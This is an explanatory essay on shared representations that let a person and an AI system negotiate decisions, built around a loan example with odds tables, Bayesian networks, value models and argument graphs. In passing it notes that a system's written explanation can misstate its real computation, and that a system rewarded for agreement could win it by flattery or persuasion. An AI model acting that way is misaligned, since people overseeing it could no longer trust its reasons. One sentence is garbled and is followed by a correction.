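# Shared Representations for Human-AI Negotiation and Joint Review of Decisions

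## What a shared representation is and which disagreements it can settle

A shared representation is an external description of a decision that a person and an AI system can both read and change. The decision depends on this description, which can be a table, a diagram, a program or a page of structured text. Shared representations are used in joint decisions, where a person and an AI both contribute judgement, whoever has the final say. The idea draws on research into how people understand each other in conversation, studies of teams, and the design of interactive software.

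Suppose a loan officer and an AI system at a bank have to decide whether to lend to a small business. The applicant's accounts show good cash reserves, but its credit file shows repeated late payments. The system has processed both and recommends declining. The officer leans towards approving because the owner has told her that the business just won a contract, which should bring in steady income. The contract doesn't appear in any file.

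She could overrule the system, and that may work out well if she is right about the contract. But she may be giving too much weight to one good conversation, and she would lose whatever the system got right about the late payments. If she defers to the system instead, the decision ignores the contract. She and the system need a place to record the contract alongside the reserves and the late payments, so that it gets the right weight in the decision.

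### Three conditions

Such a place has to meet three conditions. Both sides must be able to read it to find out what the decision is currently based on. Both must be able to change it. The decision must also depend on it, so that when someone changes an entry, the AI's decision changes in the way the representation implies. A representation with this last property is *faithful*.

A bank's screens may already show several things that resemble a shared representation but are not one. For example, the system may print a short explanation with its recommendation, such as "decline, chiefly because of late payments, despite adequate reserves". The officer can copy and rewrite this text, but her edits do not change the recommendation, because the system produced the text after reaching its result and does not use the text to revise it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation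 Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, add that the explanation comes too late for the person as well, because someone who sees a recommendation before looking at the evidence or forming a judgement must work backwards from the answer.

A dashboard with the reserves, the payment history and a risk score does better on dependence if the score is calculated from the figures on display. But the officer can't write on it. She can change the date range or hide a column, but that only changes her view, and there is no field where she can enter a contract. Adding a field for expected income that feeds the score would remove this objection.

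A chat transcript comes closer to being a shared representation, since both sides write in it and a language model's next reply depends on its contents, but neither side can read the current state of the decision from it. *Working Through Representation* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes four mismatches between a conversation and the work it is about, and all four occur in the loan case. The officer's remark about the contract sits inside a longer message, so nobody can point to it as an item (a mismatch of unit). The transcript preserves the order in which things came up, but not the fact that the contract bears on the late payments (relation). If the officer first guessed at the contract's value and later corrected herself, both guesses remain and nothing marks which one is current (state). When she opens a new session the next morning, she has to collect the relevant pieces and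 paste them in again (progression). A capable model may well sort all this out unaided, but the officer has no way to check that it did.

Chen and colleagues also compared 58 papers on systems for people and AI agents. Many of these systems let an agent add its output to an editable canvas, outline or table. Fewer let it reorganise existing content, and only a smaller group used the representation to guide changes to documents or tools outside it. This last gap matters for decisions because even a careful map of a loan is just another explanation if the scoring system never uses it. In the researchers' three-month study, seven experienced users of AI agents at first had to transfer context by hand from the new workspace to their usual tools. Once the researchers connected the two, the workspace could guide what the agents did elsewhere. Because the study followed only seven people working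 on tasks they chose themselves, it can show how people come to use such a workspace, but not whether it improves their decisions.

A single page would be enough to meet these conditions. Each line would give a consideration, its direction (for or against the loan) and its importance, and a program would compute the recommendation from the lines. If the officer adds a line for the contract and the system lowers its importance because no document supports it, the recommendation changes and anyone can trace the change to that line. Wang and Lu's *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* is a conceptual proposal for collaborative work in general. It calls for a persistent, explicit and editable description of the activity, which it contrasts with plans, histories and execution logs. This description also determines which operations are valid and which tools the system should call, so the work depends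 on it. The loan page is much smaller, but its requirements are similar.

### The page, the head and the network

"Representation" has two other common uses, and confusing them with the external kind causes mistakes. A mental model is what someone believes about how a task or a partner works. The officer has one mental model of how small businesses fail and another of the AI system ("it's hard on late payers"). A neural network has internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers it computes between input and output. Training shapes these patterns, and the officer can't read them or edit them by hand. Only the external representation is accessible to both the officer and the AI system.

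In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that a common document doesn't ensure a common understanding. They distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of what people and agents do, and they point out that a document can persist while its significance changes. A line about the new contract, for example, stays on the page after the customer has cancelled. They also cite a 2026 result by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that files of background context made AI agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. But they also recall older research on "boundary objects", artefacts that let groups cooperate while each interprets them differently. So the officer and the system don't need the same picture of the business, as long as their pictures are compatible enough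 for the decision at hand.

Confusing the page with the network seems to me-free observers like a smaller error, and it is probably the worse one.

(Correction: the sentence above should read "Confusing the page with the network looks like a smaller error, and it is probably the worse one.")

An AI system can describe late payments as a "moderate concern" while the computation inside its network gives them nearly all the weight in its recommendation. The description is sure to match the computation only if a program computes the decision from the written page. Otherwise, someone has to test whether they match. A crude test is to delete the line about late payments and see whether the recommendation changes.

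### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand concerns conversation. Common ground is what both sides know and know that the other knows. The OECS (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science) entry on common ground traces the idea through the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker to the psychologist Herbert Clark. The second half of the definition creates an endless series of conditions. For the contract to be common ground between the officer and a colleague, both must know about it, each must know that the other knows, each must know that the other knows that, and so on. Nobody checks all of this in their head, since for two people the first four levels alone contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 propositions.

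Lewis's way out was to rest common ground on a shared basis. Let *p* be "the business has a new contract" and let *b* be some public fact, such as a line on a page that both people have open. Then *p* is common ground if:

1. each has the information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each that both have that information;
3. *b* indicates to each that *p*.

This is finite, and it explains what a shared page adds to a private note or a silently uploaded file. It fits less well when the other party is an AI system. A line that the system demonstrably processes before each recommendation can serve as *b* for practical purposes, but the encyclopedia entry stresses that chatbots lack the life histories and community memberships that people use to infer what a partner already knows.

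After one party writes the line, the other still has to show that they understood it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides a contribution to a conversation into a presentation and an acceptance, in which the partner gives evidence of having understood. This process, called grounding, ends when both believe that the partner has understood well enough "for current purposes", so a small loan needs less grounding than one that could ruin the branch's results for the year. Lindley and colleagues cite research finding that language models do less grounding than people do.

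In 1995, Roschelle and Teasley described how people solving a problem together use such exchanges to build a joint problem space, which includes the possible actions, the solutions and the relevant knowledge. Research on human teams uses a related concept, the shared mental model. Team members coordinate better when they have compatible beliefs about the task and about one another's roles and abilities. Lindley and colleagues note that this never required everyone to know the same things. The officer doesn't need to know how the system scores a payment history if she knows when to rely on the score. The evidence for teams of people and AI was thin when Srivastava and colleagues reviewed it in 2023. Few studies had tried to measure shared mental models, and one that found a link with trust relied on participants' own ratings.

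The part about action comes from software design. In *Agency plus Automation*, Heer (2019) objected to the long-standing focus on full automation and proposed that people and algorithms work through shared representations of a task, which the software combines with predictions of what the person may want to do. *Agency plus Automation* illustrates this with three systems, and the slides for his earlier talk, *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018), give the details.

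Data Wrangler helps users clean up messy tables. The user highlights part of the data, the software predicts which transformations the user has in mind, and the user previews them, adjusts them and picks one. Each transformation is a statement in a small programming language, so the result is a script that the user can run again on new data. Voyager helps people explore a data set by listing charts related to the one on the screen. It specifies them in Vega-Lite, a charting language, and ranks them using a model of good design. Predictive Translation Memory, whose shared representation is ordinary text, suggests completions while a translator types and adapts them to what the translator has written.

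The results were good, but they raised some concerns. Data Wrangler cut the time people needed to specify a transformation, though users often ignored suggestions they had not prompted. Voyager's users saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as users of existing tools, but one mentioned "thinking less" because of it. Professional translators worked slightly more slowly with Predictive Translation Memory than when they corrected finished machine output, but they translated better. Some complained that the machine influenced their wording. A representation can therefore meet all three conditions and still weaken the human judgement it should draw on.

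Heer's cases also leave out systems that have their own grounds for disagreeing with the user. The user of Data Wrangler knows what a clean table looks like, the software tries to infer it, and the user can correct a wrong guess with a click. In the loan case, the system's grounds for declining may be better than the officer's grounds for approving.

### Words, facts and priorities

The officer and the system can disagree about what a word means. Suppose the system's data label every payment that arrived after its due date as late, while the officer calls a payment late only if a creditor had to chase it. From the same ledger, the system may find a bad payment record and the officer a tolerable one. More information about the business will not resolve this, but a shared representation can do so almost by itself, because the two can write one definition into the entry and the decision will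 then follow it. They still need to test the definition on some actual payments, since people can accept the same wording and apply it differently.

They can also disagree about the facts. The officer expects the contract to bring in steady income, but the system has no document confirming this and assigns it a low probability. Only evidence can settle this, such as a signed copy of the contract or a call to the customer. The page can't supply that evidence, but it can show whether it is worth getting. If the recommendation is the same with or without the contract, the officer doesn't need to call the customer.

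They may also agree on every definition and fact but disagree about the decision because their priorities differ. The officer is more concerned than the system about turning away a sound business, and the system gives more weight to avoiding a loss. An AI system's priorities in this sense are whatever trade-off its training or instructions built in, and quite possibly nobody at the bank chose it deliberately. Evidence about the applicant won't resolve this disagreement, but the representation can make the trade-off explicit so that the two can bargain over it or someone with the authority to set the bank's lending policy can decide it.

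In practice these disagreements are mixed together. "This business is too risky" may mean that default is likely, that default would be costly, or that the speaker uses "risky" for any firm with late payments. It usually helps to agree on what the words mean first, since some disagreements about facts disappear once both sides use a term the same way. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* follows this order in its example, where agents planning a client's vacation start from a common language, then align their views of which values of each criterion are acceptable, and only then look for a plan.

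The order can fail because the choice of a definition can reflect a priority. A cautious lender has reason to prefer the broad meaning of "late", while an officer who wants the loan approved has reason to prefer the narrow one. If the page has a single entry for "risk", the two can argue about it for a long time without discovering that one means the chance of default and the other means the damage a default would cause.

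## Choosing a formal vocabulary for evidence, causes and priorities

A formal vocabulary is a fixed set of terms with rules for combining them, so that a program can compute a conclusion from what is on the loan page. It would give the page separate terms for the chance of a default and the damage a default would do. Such vocabularies take effort to learn and restrict what people can say. AI systems now converse fluently in ordinary language, so the officer could instead tell the system about the contract and ask it to think again.

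### Whether plain language is enough

Plain language lets the officer record anything, including things no designer foresaw, such as that the owner became vague when she asked about one supplier. She needs no training to use it, and a manager or applicant needs none to read the record later. Ink & Switch's *Changing the Frame*, an essay on software for formal modelling, describes how strongly people prefer loose tools such as spreadsheets. A stricter tool can leave them unable to express what they mean, and most would rather work messily than get stuck.

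In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, also answers a more philosophical objection. The objection is that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. (Their errors in reading formal logic matter most in review.) They also have to use informal judgement to decide whether a formal statement captures what they want, so they might as well apply that judgement to the decision itself. Dalrymple replies that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and when one person sees the same case presented in two ways, and that written laws have done much to limit harm.

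The best-known argument for symbols predates today's chat systems. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the ways a person and an AI system could communicate. People could learn to read the system's internal representations, but that would wrongly put the burden on them. The two could exchange raw data, such as images or recordings of behaviour, but this overloads people when a decision has many steps and rests on knowledge they can state. For example, the officer would struggle to convey "a signed contract can outweigh late payments" by ranking pairs of old loan files. The paper therefore argues for symbols that already mean something to people. The system can still use any representation internally, and the other ways of communicating remain available.

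English words are symbols too, so this argument shows only that the officer and the system need a common language, which a fluent language model already has. The reason to add a formal vocabulary is that ordinary sentences don't determine a result. If the officer changes a factor from 0.25 to 0.5, arithmetic determines how far the recommendation should move, but no rule determines this when she changes "serious concern" to "moderate concern".

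Ink & Switch argue that people should work with the formal model themselves, rather than leave it hidden behind a language model that translates in both directions, as some would prefer. They say that building a model forces people to sharpen their ideas, and that people who stop doing it lose some of their ability to think about the problem. This is plausible, but the essay offers no experiment to support it. Its worked example gives a more practical reason, which is that a formal layer lets the user check a language model's proposals instead of taking them on trust. The US government publishes a sample of airline itineraries as three tables, which cover tickets, directions of travel and single flights. A language model drafts a schema, which is a formal description of how the tables fit together, and a type checker then tests every row against it. The user can add a rule, for instance that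 a flight must belong to the same ticket as its direction of travel. Language models are good at proposing such rules, and many of the proposals hold when the checker runs them against the data, but some fail.

The same division of labour suits the bank. The officer mentions the contract in English, a language model drafts an entry for it, and a program recomputes the result. She then has to read the entry itself, since a model's summary of it may be wrong.

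A fixed vocabulary will still lack terms that somebody needs. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a system in which users define concepts through positive and negative examples. The system tries to explain its plan in those concepts, and if it can't, it infers that the vocabulary is incomplete. A system can also force what a person has said into its existing terms, which is harder to notice. For example, it might file the contract under "expected income" and lose the fact that the new customer pays promptly. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should stay somewhat uncertain about any such interpretation. Ink & Switch want strict vocabularies that users can easily change, which sounds right but is hard to build.

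For most decisions, it is probably enough to formalise the few items the result depends on and keep the rest as notes beside them.

### Weight-of-evidence tables

The simplest useful form is a table that records how far each piece of evidence moves the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The rule for combining evidence is:

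odds after the evidence = prior odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

Each factor is a likelihood ratio:

factor = P(evidence if the business repays) ÷ P(evidence if it defaults)

A factor of 2 for good reserves means they are twice as common among businesses that repay as among those that default. A factor below 1 counts against the loan.

Suppose four in five comparable applicants repay, so the prior odds of repayment are 4 to 1. The bank approves a loan if the probability of repayment is at least 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The officer and the system fill in the table as follows.

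| Entry | AI system | Officer | AI system, contract accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of repayment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Good cash reserves | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Late payments | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 |
| New contract | not entered | × 2 | × 2 |
| Resulting odds | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Probability of repayment | 67% | 89% | 80% |

The system starts at 67% and declines, while the officer starts at 89% and approves. They disagree about two entries, the contract and the late payments. If the system accepts the contract, the result is 80% on its own reading of the late payments and 89% on the officer's. Both figures are above 75%, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about the late payments.

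If the system instead adopted the officer's factor for the late payments and ignored the contract, the odds would be 4 × 2 × 0.5 = 4, again 80%. The officer therefore needs to win only one of the two points. She should pick the contract, because producing a signed contract is easier than reaching agreement on what a payment record shows about a business. She doesn't have to convince the system that the contract deserves a factor of 2. If the system kept all its other factors, 1.5 would bring the odds to exactly 3.

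The wording of an entry affects its factor. "The owner says she has a contract" is weaker evidence than "there is a signed contract on file", because an owner in trouble also has reason to mention a contract. The two sides can also dispute the prior, because someone has to decide which past applicants are comparable.

People often record the factors as logarithms so that they can add them instead of multiplying. In base 2, the reserves count +1, the late payments −2 or −1, and the contract +1. The prior contributes +2, and approval requires a total of about 1.58. In this form it is easy to see that the system's late-payment entry of −2 cancels the prior.

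*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) gives a reason to show evidence this way. Decision aids usually recommend an answer and then justify it, which invites people to follow it blindly or ignore it. Miller proposes that they instead present the evidence for and against each option a person is considering. This is a position paper, and trials of weight-of-evidence displays came later. The loan table departs from this proposal by computing a total, but the software could hide the total until the officer has filled in her own column. Miller also lists what good decision support should help with, including the likelihood of outcomes, their value to those affected, and trade-offs. The table covers likelihood but not the reason for the 75% threshold.

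Its main weakness is that multiplying the factors is valid only if the entries are independent given the outcome. That is, among businesses that repay, knowing the reserves must not help predict the late payments, and the same must hold among businesses that default. There is reason to doubt this here, because a business that pays its suppliers late holds on to its cash for longer, so some of its reserves may be money it owes.

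Suppose that, for a business known to pay late, the reserves should have a factor of only 1.2. With the contract accepted, the odds are then 4 × 1.2 × 0.25 × 2 = 2.4 (71%) on the system's reading of the late payments and 4.8 (83%) on the officer's. The threshold now lies between these results, so the loan decision depends on the dispute they had set aside. Before using a table to dismiss a disagreement, they should check whether any two entries could come from the same source. They can correct for an overlap by judging each factor given the entries above it, but this becomes difficult with more than a few entries.

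### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network represents such connections directly in a diagram. Each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it, usually from cause to effect. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. A program can use these tables to compute the probability of any variable's states given what is known about the other variables.

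In the loan case, the officer might draw two arrows into "late payments", one from "weak management" and one from "slow-paying customer". Suppose one applicant in five has weak management, one in five has a slow-paying customer, and the two are independent. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a business pays late exactly when at least one of these is present. Then 36% of applicants pay late, and the probability that a late-paying business has weak management is 0.20 ÷ 0.36, or 56%. If the officer then learns that the business has a slow-paying customer, the probability drops back to 20%, because the customer accounts for the late payments and they no longer count as evidence of weak management. Statisticians call this explaining away, and a plain weight-of-evidence table can't show it.

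*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared human judgements with those of language models on small networks with two causes and one effect. People did little explaining away, and they often treated variables as related when the network implied that they were independent. Most of the models followed the rules much more closely, although the smaller and older ones did worse when given irrelevant or abstract content. A loan officer may therefore go on blaming the management after hearing about the slow customer, while the system adjusts its judgement and she can't see why. Showing her the network would make that step visible. But the experiments covered only this one shape of network, and they gave people a few causes to consider rather than a loan file.

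A Bayesian network also distinguishes observing a variable from changing it. *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) uses one to model whether people in India intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. In the model, 53% of all customers have a high intention to do so, compared with 84% of those who feel confident of following the treatment. Most of this difference arises because confident people also tend to have a favourable attitude. Setting confidence to high for everyone, while leaving its causes alone, raises the overall share only from 53% to 54%, which suggests that a clinic would gain little by building confidence alone.

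Good reserves are evidence of a healthy business, but a borrower who builds them up only because a bank makes them a condition of a loan doesn't gain the other strengths that reserves usually indicate. To estimate what the condition would achieve, the program cuts the arrows in the causal graph that lead into the variable the bank controls, then recomputes.

The two sides can dispute whether an arrow belongs in the diagram, which way it points, and the numbers in the tables. The numbers take the most work, because a variable with *k* states needs *k* − 1 probabilities for every combination of its causes' states, and each additional cause multiplies the number of combinations. In Rahul and Chowdhury's model, intention has two states and four causes, one with two states and three with three states, so it needs 54 probabilities. The whole network of eight variables needs 99, which is a lot to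 ask of an expert, but a table of every possible combination of the eight variables would need 1,943.

Networks also can't contain loops. For example, late payments may lead suppliers to demand cash in advance, which drains the reserves and causes more late payments. A modeller can represent this loop by repeating the variables for each month, but this makes the diagram much larger.

A Bayesian network gives probabilities but no decision. An influence diagram adds nodes for the choices and for the value of each outcome. If the bank gains *G* when a loan is repaid and loses *L* when the borrower defaults, lending has a positive expected value if:

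*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *L* ÷ *G*

So the bank's threshold of 3 to 1 means it judges that a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan earns. An officer who also cares about losing a sound customer would put *G* higher. If she persuaded the bank that the ratio is only 2 to 1, the threshold would fall to 67%, and the system's original figures would put the loan exactly at the threshold. The officer could therefore accept all of the system's probabilities and still disagree with it about the loan.

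An influence diagram can also show whether more evidence is worth its cost. Suppose the bank earns 10,000 on a repaid loan and loses 30,000 on a default, and the system estimates a 25% chance that the contract exists. Without checking, the system would decline the loan and the bank would earn nothing. If a phone call confirms the contract, the probability of repayment is 80% and lending is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 30,000 = 2,000. The call is therefore worth 0.25 × 2,000 = 500 on average, and the officer should make it if it costs less than that.

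The diagram requires every outcome to be valued on a single scale. This is easy enough for money but harder for goals such as treating applicants fairly or supporting local employment.

### Weighted value models

When people care about several such goals, they can score each option on each goal and give the goals weights that add up to 1. An option's value is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights:

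value = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

In a 2023 roadmap for software that helps groups decide, Turan, Collins and colleagues sketched how to obtain the weights. The software asks participants which features of a decision they care about and proposes a way to measure each one, such as the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) for fairness. All weights start equal. The software arranges a range of options on a line from worst to best, and participants move sliders to adjust the weights and watch the order change. This is easier than naming a weight in the abstract, because people can see how a weight would affect their choice.

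Suppose the loan decision has two goals, avoiding losses and serving sound businesses. The system's training has in effect weighted them 0.7 and 0.3, and the officer would reverse those weights. Someone adds an option to lend half now and the rest when the new customer's first payment arrives.

| Option | Avoiding losses | Serving sound businesses | Value to the system | Value to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
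| Decline | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Lend in full | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Lend in two stages | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Neither side ranks the staged loan first, but both put it close behind their favourite. It ranks first whenever the weight on avoiding losses is between about 0.36 and 0.67, so the two sides would not need to agree on an exact weight.

The participants can dispute the list of goals, the scores and the weights. They should agree on the scores before the weights, because a weight has no meaning until the scale is fixed. A weight of 0.7 on avoiding losses measures how much it matters to move from the worst option on that scale to the best, so adding a much riskier option would stretch the scale and change what the weight means. A weighted sum also assumes that the goals don't interact. It will misrepresent the bank's priorities if the bank would accept a loss on a loan that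 serves the town but not on any other.

A value model also hides uncertainty. The score of 0 for lending in full already depends on an estimate of how likely a default is, and the officer and the system disagree about that estimate. If they argue about weights before they agree on the estimate, they may mistake a disagreement about facts for one about priorities.

### Drafting a model with a language model

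Until recently, the work of filling in all these numbers was a good reason not to use formal models. Rahul and Chowdhury gave most of that work to a language model. They chose the variables, states and arrows themselves, drawing on theories from health psychology. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 100 customers of different ages, regions and occupations, and answer as each of them for every combination of causes in the network. For each probability, they discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and averaged the rest. This took 8,601 calls and about two hours, and cost about six dollars. The user can inspect the resulting tables and overwrite any row that looks wrong.

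Getting the numbers now takes little effort, but it is much less clear whether they are accurate. Rahul and Chowdhury checked the network against eleven expectations from the same theories. Seven held, three failed and one was inconclusive. The language model was presumably trained on a great deal of text about those theories, so agreement with them is weak evidence about real customers. Rahul and Chowdhury interpret the failures as discoveries about how customers think, but they could as easily be errors in the numbers. They also re-estimated the network's tables from 100,000 simulated records, which adds no information because the records were generated from those same tables. The hundred personas all came from one model, so their answers are not independent, and trimming removes odd answers but leaves any bias they all share. Rahul and Chowdhury acknowledge that they have no real-world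 validation and suggest treating the model's numbers as a starting point to be corrected with real data.

A bank would have a further problem if the system that recommends declining a loan also supplied the numbers, because its factor of 0.25 for late payments would look like neutral background. The bank should record who or what supplied each number, and use its own loan records where it has them.

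Language models can also help with the structure. Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, proposes that a person and an AI system build, criticise and revise explicit models of causes and goals together. A language model would turn conversation into edits to a graph, while a separate program would check the graph for consistency and record where each edit came from. In Jain's running example, a pupil draws correct diagrams of Newton's third law but explains them wrongly. An AI assistant suggests to the teacher that the problem may be language, the two of them test this, and the outcome stays in the model for later lessons.

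The proposal measures differences about how the world works separately from differences about what matters. If both sides have drawn their causal beliefs as graphs, one can count the arrows that would have to change to turn one graph into the other. A system trained to reduce that number could succeed by agreeing with everything the person says or by persuading the person to adopt its own beliefs. Jain recognises both risks and wants the system to contest a belief when the evidence is against it. But the proposal is a research agenda, not a tested system, and it leaves open how to reward agreement reached for good reasons without rewarding agreement itself.

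### Negotiating over a model of the world

In Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture (2022), people negotiate over a formal model of the world, and AI systems may act only on plans worked out within that model. AI "modellers" draft descriptions of how the world works, and people review them much as programmers review code. "Elicitors" help people state what they want in the model's terms. Some elicitors look for outcomes that satisfy the stated wishes but that the people would hate, which helps people discover wishes they stated badly.

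davidad also wanted a record of every change to the model, including who has reviewed it, where people defer to one another and where they have agreed to disagree. Preferences have their own record, because a preference expressed in terms of a causal model needs revision when the model changes. A solver then selects a plan that nobody could improve for one party without making it worse for another, and the people affected decide whether to put it into practice. Turan and colleagues planned to begin with ordinary institutional decisions, such as dividing a budget among proposals. In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note calling the original text largely outdated and referring readers to his new programme.

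That programme is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. It originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", systems that use a formal world model and written safety specifications to check what other AI systems do. Somebody has to decide what the specifications should require, so ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, asked for ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, and for bargaining methods for when their goals can't be reconciled. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six funded teams, including Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick, which studies how to combine people's safety preferences.

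The programme has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update reports that Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million into modelling and verification tools and treats international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely to come in time. Cybersecurity is the first application, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows funding open for it, while some of the theory projects have closed and others continue. The programme ends in late 2027.

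In Ammann's thesis, people have a narrower but still essential job, which is to understand the specifications and assumptions. As AI agents write and check more of the proofs, any remaining errors are increasingly likely to be in these. The thesis includes bargaining over preferences only as an open problem. Someone setting up a loan process can therefore borrow the design, in particular the separate records for facts and preferences, but can't yet get a finished tool for negotiating over them.

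The nearest thing to one is probably CatColab, a web application for building formal models together. Topos Institute's *CatColab* page describes the aim as letting anyone contribute what they know in a language that suits them, from ordinary prose to differential equations. A user chooses a "logic", which determines what kinds of things a model can contain, and then builds the model in a notebook that mixes formal statements with text. The software keeps the model strictly separate from any analysis of it, such as a simulation or a search for feedback loops, so two people can agree on a model but disagree about what to compute from it.

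Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), released in June, lets users assemble a large model from smaller ones that share variables, in every logic. It also keeps a history of time-stamped edits that users can step through and undo, which anyone reviewing a decision would want. Much of the current work concerns scientific modelling. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026), for instance, describes efforts to connect CatColab to physics simulation software. A bank could use CatColab's feedback diagrams to study how late payments and supplier terms reinforce each other across its borrowers, but a spreadsheet with the odds formula is more practical for a single loan.

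ARIA also provides most of the funding for Topos's UK branch, according to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician whose work the programme uses. He decided not to take part because he has always preferred to avoid AI-related work. He thinks the project might make AI better but could also have bad effects.

### Which form for which disagreement

It is usually best to start with the smallest form that can represent the disagreement, and move to a larger one only when something important doesn't fit. If the dispute is about reasons that nobody can sensibly put numbers on, an argument graph, which shows which claims support or attack others, may fit better than any of the forms below.

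| Form | Disagreement it suits | What the two sides can change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition in plain language | Words: what counts as a late payment | The wording and the example cases | How the definition affects the result |
| Weight-of-evidence table | Facts: how strongly each item counts | Prior odds, entries and factors | Links between entries; the reason for the threshold |
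| Bayesian network | Facts: what causes what, and whether two items are really one | Arrows and probabilities | Priorities; feedback loops, unless the variables are repeated over time |
| Influence diagram | Facts and priorities together; whether to gather more evidence | All of the network, plus choices, gains and losses | Goals that people can't put on one scale |
| Weighted value model | Priorities: which goals matter more | Goals, scores and weights | How likely each outcome is; goals that interact |

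## Writing the decision as an argument that both sides can change

Suppose the officer learns from the bank's payments department that the bank caused some of the late payments by processing transfers late. In a weight-of-evidence table, she could only change the factor for late payments, and a later reader would see the new number without the reason for it. In an argument graph, she can add this finding as a separate entry, linked to the claim it undermines.

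The simplest argument graphs contain only claims and attacks, without numbers. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a standard way to evaluate them. The method accepts every claim that has no attackers, rejects the claims those attack, accepts any claim whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Nothing attacks the bank error claim, so it is accepted, the late payments objection is rejected, and no objection to the loan remains. This method may suit reasons that nobody wants to quantify, but here it rejects the whole objection even though the bank caused only some of the late payments.

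### How the strengths combine

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework adds support links to a set of claims and attack links, and gives each claim a base strength between 0 and 1 that represents how convincing it is on its own. A rule computes each claim's final strength from its base strength and the final strengths of the claims that attack or support it. The calculation starts with the claims that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base strength, and works towards the decision.

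Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule from 2016 called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines a claim's supporters into one number, *s*, and its attackers into another, *a*:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …

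Either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. A claim with base strength *b* then has the final strength:

*b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*) if *s* ≥ *a*

*b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*) if *a* > *s*

Stronger support therefore moves the claim part of the way to 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way to 0.

In the loan case, "approve" has a base strength of 0.5, and the bank lends if the final strength is above 0.5. The reserves support it with 0.6 and the late payments attack it with 0.7, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the recommendation is to decline. The contract adds support of 0.4, which brings combined support to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76 and raises "approve" to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53.

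The officer then adds the bank error as an attack of 0.5 on the claim about late payments. That claim drops to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and "approve" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.705.

| Claims in the graph | Combined support | Combined attack | "Approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, late payments | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus the contract | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus the bank error | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.705 |

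A strength of 0.705 does not mean a 70.5% chance of repayment, so the bank can't compare it with its 75% threshold.

### Letting a language model write the graph

Freedman and colleagues have a language model write the claims and a separate program compute the verdict. They call the result an argumentative language model. It checks whether a statement is true in four steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the statement and one against it, unless it finds no convincing one. In a deeper version it does the same for each of those arguments, which makes seven claims in all.
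2. In separate prompts, the model rates from 0 to 100% how convincing each argument is. These ratings become the base strengths. The statement itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence that it is true.
3. An ordinary program applies DF-QuAD and returns "true" if the statement ends above 0.5.
4. A person who disagrees changes a strength or adds a claim, and the program recomputes the verdict.

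The language model takes no part in the third step, so the verdict always follows from the graph. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer doesn't have to follow from the written steps. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a strength of 0.9 to an argument that rested on a fallacy, and the verdict was wrong. Lowering that strength to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

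*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. It displays the graph with a slider for each base strength and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also upload documents for the model to use, or type a fact into a chat window and have the software add it as a claim in the right place. The officer could upload the credit file and type in what she knows about the contract. The application generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading people, and handles one yes-or-no decision and one user at a time.

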